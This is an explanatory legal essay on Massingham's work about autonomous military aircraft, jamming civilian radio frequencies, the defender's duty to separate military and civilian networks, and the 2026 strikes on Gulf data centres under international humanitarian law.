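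### Pilot intervention, the Loyal Wingman and the Euro Hawk

In *Navigating to autonomy*, published in the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies* in 2021, Massingham concluded that Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Regulations excluded autonomous aircraft from deployment. She explained that the regulations required every uncrewed aircraft to have a qualified remote pilot who could intervene at "all stages of the flight", for example by changing the flight path.

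The exclusion still allowed an aircraft to fly itself if a pilot could step in. The official guidance also made an exception for when the communication link fails, which is when an aircraft most needs to fly without a pilot's control. The regulations covered flight safety and, as Massingham noted, did not limit a commander's decision about when or how to use weapons, so a pilot's ability to change course did not guarantee that anyone had judged the target. The military chain of command was responsible for safety. Under one version of the rules, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *DASR UAS*, the relevant command or Defence group had to authorise every uncrewed flight.

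Massingham had in mind the Loyal Wingman, an aircraft that Boeing developed in Australia and the air force now calls the MQ-28A Ghost Bat. It flies in teams with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It first flew on 27 February 2021 at Woomera in South Australia, on a preprogrammed route under remote supervision, according to Devitt and Copeland in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence*. The air force announced an order for six. Massingham (2021) wrote in *Boeing to build AI military aircraft in Australia* that its main task was surveillance and reconnaissance but that it could also carry weapons, and that its designers ultimately wanted it to complete flights without real-time human oversight.

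Australia's existing drones needed one operating team per aircraft, whereas a small team could deploy many aircraft like the Loyal Wingman. That is a large part of their military appeal. But each person would have less time to notice a bus beside a trailer, so people would have to make more of the judgments before take-off.

Massingham used the Euro Hawk, a German uncrewed surveillance aircraft that cost nearly US$800 million and never entered service, to warn against leaving the law until late in a project. She wrote in the Lowy Institute's *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list* that Germany cancelled it partly because it could not get clearance to fly in European airspace. Among other problems, it lacked the required on-board system for sensing and avoiding other aircraft. Its failure concerned air safety rather than targeting law, so it is only an analogy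 for weapons. But the lesson about timing still applies, because a missing recall function or town test is also much easier to fix before the aircraft is built.

Massingham expected the intervention rule to change. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority updated its regulations every six months and could easily remove the requirement, she noted, though she wrote that such a policy shift "cannot be undertaken lightly". In its *Notice of Proposed Amendment for DASR Change Proposal 2024-003 Revision 0* (2025), the authority proposed a major update to the rules on uncrewed aircraft, for release in July 2026. It did so because the old risk controls were "not supporting investment and speed to capability", according to its *DASR Amendment Record*. Massingham's account of the intervention rule therefore describes the law as of 2021 and may now be out of date.

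The aircraft had developed more slowly. In December 2025 the air force's Air and Space Power Centre (2025) still described Loyal Wingman-type aircraft as semi-autonomous, "designed to team with humans, not replace them".

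## How do the rules apply when military systems share networks, frequencies and airspace with civilians?

Massingham applied the targeting rules in most detail in her 2021 paper on the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies from radio waves to gamma rays. Aircraft that fly in teams exchange data by radio, over frequencies that ambulance services, airports and phone companies may also need. Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place at the same time can drown each other out. Armed forces also do this on purpose by jamming, flooding an enemy's frequency with noise so that messages can't get through. The Australian air force's EA-18G Growler, for instance, can disrupt enemy radars and communications.

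### Can anyone attack a frequency?

Distinction and proportionality protect civilians and civilian objects mainly from attacks. If jamming is not an attack, an air force could jam an ambulance service's communications without having to weigh the harm under the proportionality rule. If a frequency is not an object, blocking it does not in itself damage a civilian object, though the deaths of patients who waited too long for help could still count as civilian harm.

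Massingham leaves both questions open. She draws on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. By her account, most of the experts thought that a military objective must be something an attacker can physically destroy. But most also accepted that an operation against data can be an attack if it stops infrastructure from working. Liivoja and McCormack, whom she cites, object that requiring a military objective to be tangible leaves out how much an attacker can gain by destroying data.

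The case for calling data an object seems stronger than the case for calling a frequency one. An attacker can permanently delete a hospital's patient records, but a jammed frequency is usable again once the jamming stops. Article 52(2) mentions neutralising an object as well as destroying it, and neutralisation can be temporary, but it is still simpler to treat the transmitter or receiver as the object, since both are physical.

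States have not agreed on the meaning of "attack" either. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, sort national positions into restrictive and expansive ones. Under Canada's 2022 statement, which appears in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, cyber activities are attacks if a state could reasonably expect them to injure people or damage objects. The statement adds that this "could include harmful effects above a de minimis threshold on cyber infrastructure", or on systems that rely on it. Cutting off an emergency line for a day would presumably meet that test, while causing a minute of static would not.

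Massingham avoids the disagreement by relying on the duty of constant care in Article 57(1), which applies to military operations whether or not they are attacks. She finds it hard to see how an operation could comply with that duty if it cut off frequencies that were "imperative for civilian health and emergency services", even when its target was a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care*, another scholar applies the same duty to the protection of civilians' data in war.

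Her conclusion goes further than the text supports. A duty to take care does not require a particular result, and the proportionality rule allows an attacker to cause some civilian deaths for a large enough advantage. It would be odd if jamming, which usually does less harm than bombing, were subject to a stricter limit. A more defensible reading is that those planning the jamming must find out who else uses the frequency, keep the power and duration as low as the mission allows, and stop if ambulance crews unexpectedly lose contact.

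### A mast that soldiers and ambulance crews share

Suppose an army brigade and a regional ambulance service transmit from the same mast. On Massingham's analysis, the brigade's use makes the mast a military objective if disabling it offers a definite military advantage. The ambulance service's use doesn't change that, because in law an object is either civilian or a military objective. The attacker considers harm to patients at the next stage, when assessing proportionality.

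Massingham follows the Tallinn Manual in counting deaths, injuries and damage that result from the loss of essential services. She regards an attack as lawful if the attacker can limit it to the part of a device that the military uses and to a specific time. A broader attack that disabled frequencies for long periods, when essential services might need them, could breach Article 51.

The expected harm depends heavily on how long the jamming lasts. In an invented example, an ambulance service dispatches crews by radio to 200 urgent calls a day. Ten minutes of jamming that spilled over onto its channel would affect one or two calls on average, while three weeks of denying the whole band would affect about 4,200. If the planner expected even one in a hundred of the 4,200 delays to be fatal, she would have to weigh 42 deaths against the value of silencing the brigade.

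Brief jamming is not automatically lawful, though. Jamming for ten minutes right after a bombardment, when every crew in the region is on the radio, could do more harm than jamming throughout a quiet day. It may also be impossible to jam only the brigade's channels. Massingham describes frequency hopping, in which a device jumps between channels, as a way to share the spectrum efficiently. But if the brigade's radios hop and the attacker can't follow them, the attacker will be tempted to jam the whole band.

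Massingham cites the bombing of Iraq's electrical grid as a warning. She writes that coalition attacks on the grid in the "Second Gulf War" disrupted water purification and sewage treatment, which led to epidemics, an estimated 100,000 deaths and a doubling of infant mortality. Her source, Rizer's *Bombing Dual-Use Targets*, which Global Policy Forum dates to May 2001, describes Operation Desert Storm in 1991. Her label is correct if the Iran–Iraq War is counted as the first Gulf War, as some people do, but many readers will take it to mean the 2003 invasion. Rizer also gives the death toll more tentatively, as "perhaps as many as 100,000 civilian deaths".

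Rizer also reports a dispute about which harm an attacker should count, and Massingham's argument depends on it. On the restrictive view, the attacker counts only immediate harm, such as harm from the explosion. On the wider view, the attacker also counts people who die later because the power is off. Rizer thought strikes on a power grid would be very easy to justify on the restrictive view if the attacker used precise weapons, and perhaps very hard to justify on the wider view.

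Nearly all the civilian harm from jamming is indirect, so proportionality would hardly limit jamming on the restrictive view. The treaty's wording favours Massingham's view, because it covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" and doesn't require the harm to be immediate. But the longer the chain of causes, the less a planner can foresee. The question has persisted since 1991. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin document a wide range of dual-use objects that US aircraft struck in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018.

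### What the defender should do beforehand

The army that put its brigade's communications on the ambulance service's mast created much of this danger. In *Taking care against the computer*, McKenzie and Massingham apply the defender's duties in Article 58 to digital infrastructure. They read these duties as covering the risks of military operations in general, because a hostile operation can disable a computer system without damaging any hardware. They call this reading the most protective and the most convincing.

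The text of Article 58(c) gives them some support, because it requires precautions against "the dangers resulting from military operations". The customary rule, as the ICRC's study words it, covers only "the effects of attacks", so the wider duty is easier to establish for a state that has ratified the Protocol than for the United States, Israel or Iran, which have not.

McKenzie and Massingham are less persuasive on Article 58(b), the rule about "densely populated areas". They argue that nothing in those words excludes a crowded computer network or radio frequency. But a populated area is a place where people live, so the phrase doesn't fit a network or a frequency. Paragraph (c) covers the same danger without relying on that reading.

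Their simplest proposal is to build entirely separate military and civilian networks where possible. They accept that this will sometimes be impossible on the internet, and more often on the radio spectrum, but they want states to identify whatever they can safely isolate. They also propose "digital markings" that hostile code could recognise, like a red cross on a hospital roof. In the journal article behind the brief, McKenzie and Massingham (2021) acknowledge that it is somewhat counterintuitive for a defender to help the attacker choose lawful targets. They favour acting at the design stage because a cyber operation may leave almost no time to protect anyone once it has begun.

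Massingham's spectrum paper sets out a dispute over how much of this the law requires. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the defender's duties are customary law and that no state appeared to contest them, and the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission took a similar view. Sassòli and Quintin call the tribunal's view "astonishing". They point out that several states insisted during the treaty negotiations that Article 58 would not restrict how they organised their national defence, and that "feasible" had to take account of military considerations. Dinstein reports that commentators tend to see the duties more as recommendations than as strict obligations.

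Jensen, whom Massingham cites in reply, argues that the defender can best protect civilians because it knows where they are and can move them. Yet an attacker who breaks the rules may face trial as a war criminal, while a defender who breaches Article 58 faces no individual criminal liability. That is a good argument for taking the defender's duty seriously, but it doesn't show how much separation is feasible. Jensen thought the United States could not feasibly segregate its cyber operations from civilian infrastructure because, as Massingham found in his *Cyber Warfare and Precautions against the Effects of Attacks* (2009), US government communications ran almost entirely over civilian lines. Still, a state that can't rebuild the internet may be able to give a new command system its own servers.

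Digital markings raise other problems. An attacker can ignore them or use them to find the hospitals that would pay a ransom fastest, and a defender can abuse them by marking a military server as a clinic. In *Signalling legal protection in a digitalizing world*, a post by ICRC and Australian Red Cross staff, Rodenhäuser, Johnston and colleagues consider digital versions of the red cross and red crescent emblems and ask whether using them would be advisable for cyber-security.

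McKenzie and Massingham do not answer these objections in their brief. A partial reply is that painted emblems have the same weaknesses, yet they still help attackers who want to obey the law and make it harder for other attackers to claim ignorance. But markings can't help much unless military and civilian systems are separate. If a server hosts both a hospital's records and an army's maps, neither label would be accurate.

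### Frequencies that change hands

Automated spectrum management could undo some of that separation. Regulators usually reserve a band for one user for years, even if it is idle most of the time. Under dynamic allocation, software finds unused frequencies and assigns them to whoever needs them at that moment. The US military's research agency ran a competition on dynamic allocation, which ended in 2019, and Australia has a project called DUST, run through the same Defence research centre that funded Massingham's paper. Armed forces have an interest in this approach because they hold large allocations but need far more capacity during exercises and operations.

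Massingham warns that this kind of sharing between military and civilian users may make it even harder to keep the two apart. If a brigade's radios can use an idle ambulance channel for thirty seconds, an enemy may have a military reason to jam that channel and can't rely on a published list of frequencies to avoid it. She still thinks automation could help protect civilians, so long as it does not jeopardise the separation that the law requires of the defender.

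The same software could also keep the ambulance service's radios working by moving them to a clear channel when someone jams their own. Massingham notes that fixed allocations can keep emergency services off frequencies that their equipment could use. One way to address both concerns would be to let emergency services borrow military frequencies but never let military radios borrow theirs. Ambulance crews would still be exposed while using a military band, so in wartime they should borrow one only as a last resort.

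### The Amazon data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Fortune (2026)). UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of deliberate targeting of such commercial data centres in a military operation. Massingham's spectrum paper and her article with McKenzie predate the strikes by more than four years, so applying them here extends her argument rather than reporting her view of the case.

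The strikes disrupted civilian services, including banking, payments, food delivery, transport and logistics, according to Buzatu (2026) in *Bombing Clouds*. Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that one can take over if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region and one in Bahrain. The backup arrangements had not allowed for several zones failing at once. None of these accounts gives a figure for deaths or injuries from the outages.

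Much less is known about military use. Iran argued that the US military had used the centres to host systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations (Lawfare). UNIDIR found no public information establishing whether the sites contributed to military operations. Just Security, as quoted by Georgia Tech, noted that the United States requires cloud companies to keep its military data on US territory or Defense Department bases. Moving such data to the Gulf centres would therefore have needed special authorisation, and Just Security knew of none.

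Before launching the drones, Iran had to do everything feasible to verify that each building was a military objective. Buzatu points out that an attacker may not strike first and verify later, and that a data centre keeps its civilian status if the attacker lacks sufficient information. The duty to verify binds Iran under customary law, even if the treaty's presumption of civilian status may not. Ten days after the strikes, the semi-official Tasnim agency listed dozens of sites in the region, including some belonging to Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" (The Intercept (2026)). Knowing which company a site belongs to doesn't establish what its servers are used for. The same questions arise about at least two data centres in Iran that US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed on 5 March.

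Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, go further and call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They also argue that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even if armed forces use it, because the bomb's effects can't be limited to the military servers. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful, but a war crimes conviction would depend on what Iranian commanders knew, which is not public. The argument about data centres fits poorly with the rule on dual-use objects, under which military use can make the building a lawful target and harm to civilian customers counts in the proportionality assessment. Under Massingham's approach, one would also ask whether the attacker could have disabled only the military part, perhaps by a cyber operation.

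UNIDIR holds that an attacker must assess the military advantage of destroying a data centre without regard to any backup systems. This is hard to accept because Article 52(2) refers to the advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If the military's software would restart in another country within seconds, destroying one building may gain the attacker very little.

Article 58 would have raised practical questions for the defender long before the war. One is whether any armed force ran its software in these buildings, and whether it could have used its own buildings instead. Buzatu cites South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center as an example of dedicated military infrastructure. Another is whether banks and government services could have kept working copies in another region. Amazon advised customers to move to another region only after the strikes.

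Where full separation isn't possible, Buzatu would have armed forces strictly compartmentalise their data and models within the shared cloud. This could help against a cyber operation, but it wouldn't stop a fire. Protection against drones requires physical separation, which Moffet and Travers think states already have a duty to provide. UNIDIR leaves open whether that duty exists. Armed forces use commercial clouds largely because these are better and faster than what governments can build, so a defence ministry could argue that leaving them isn't feasible. That argument is weaker for a targeting system than for payroll, because an enemy has much more reason to bomb a targeting system.

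It is also unclear who owed the duty. Article 58 binds parties to a conflict for civilians and objects under their control. If the US military did use the centres, it was a party. But the Emirates and Bahrain controlled the territory, and whether they were parties on 1 March is debatable. Amazon, which knew most about what its servers were running, is a private company. UNIDIR wants states and companies to settle in advance who is responsible for what.

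The US storage rule may have worked, and these buildings may have held no American military data. If so, some of the separation that McKenzie and Massingham recommend already existed, but it protected no one because Iran either couldn't see it or didn't care. Separation protects civilians only if an attacker can recognise it and is willing to respect it, and nobody has yet found a way to prove to an enemy that a data centre has no military use.

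### Military aircraft near airliners

In *Radio silence*, Massingham examined what autonomous military aircraft must communicate to fly safely in airspace shared with civil aviation. Massingham (2020) explains in the abstract of the research-paper version, *Autonomous Military Aircraft and the Importance of Communication*, that most international civil aviation rules do not apply to military aircraft, but that they must still comply with some key safety rules. She aimed to identify some of the communication requirements in peacetime and in armed conflict.

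The main treaty rule is in the 1944 Chicago Convention, which requires states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their own military, customs and police aircraft. Maluf-Mas (2025) cites *Radio silence* on the need to clarify what "due regard" means as technology advances. Under US policy, military aircraft follow civil procedures where practicable, but on some sensitive missions they may disregard air traffic control and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Russia appeared to take a stricter position in March 2023, when two of its fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone that then crashed into the Black Sea. Russia complained that the drone had its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to others, switched off in a zone Russia had declared restricted.

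Maluf-Mas wants the International Civil Aviation Organization to set common standards for transponders, contact with controllers and minimum distances near disputed airspace. Such standards would be more useful with autonomous aircraft, which have no pilot on board for an airline crew to radio. But they would be hard to follow in a war, because a transponder reveals the aircraft's position to the enemy and jamming can cut off its contact with controllers. Massingham notes in the spectrum paper that developers are building some highly autonomous systems specifically to work without communications. Such an aircraft would need its own way to detect airliners and keep clear of them, which the Euro Hawk lacked.
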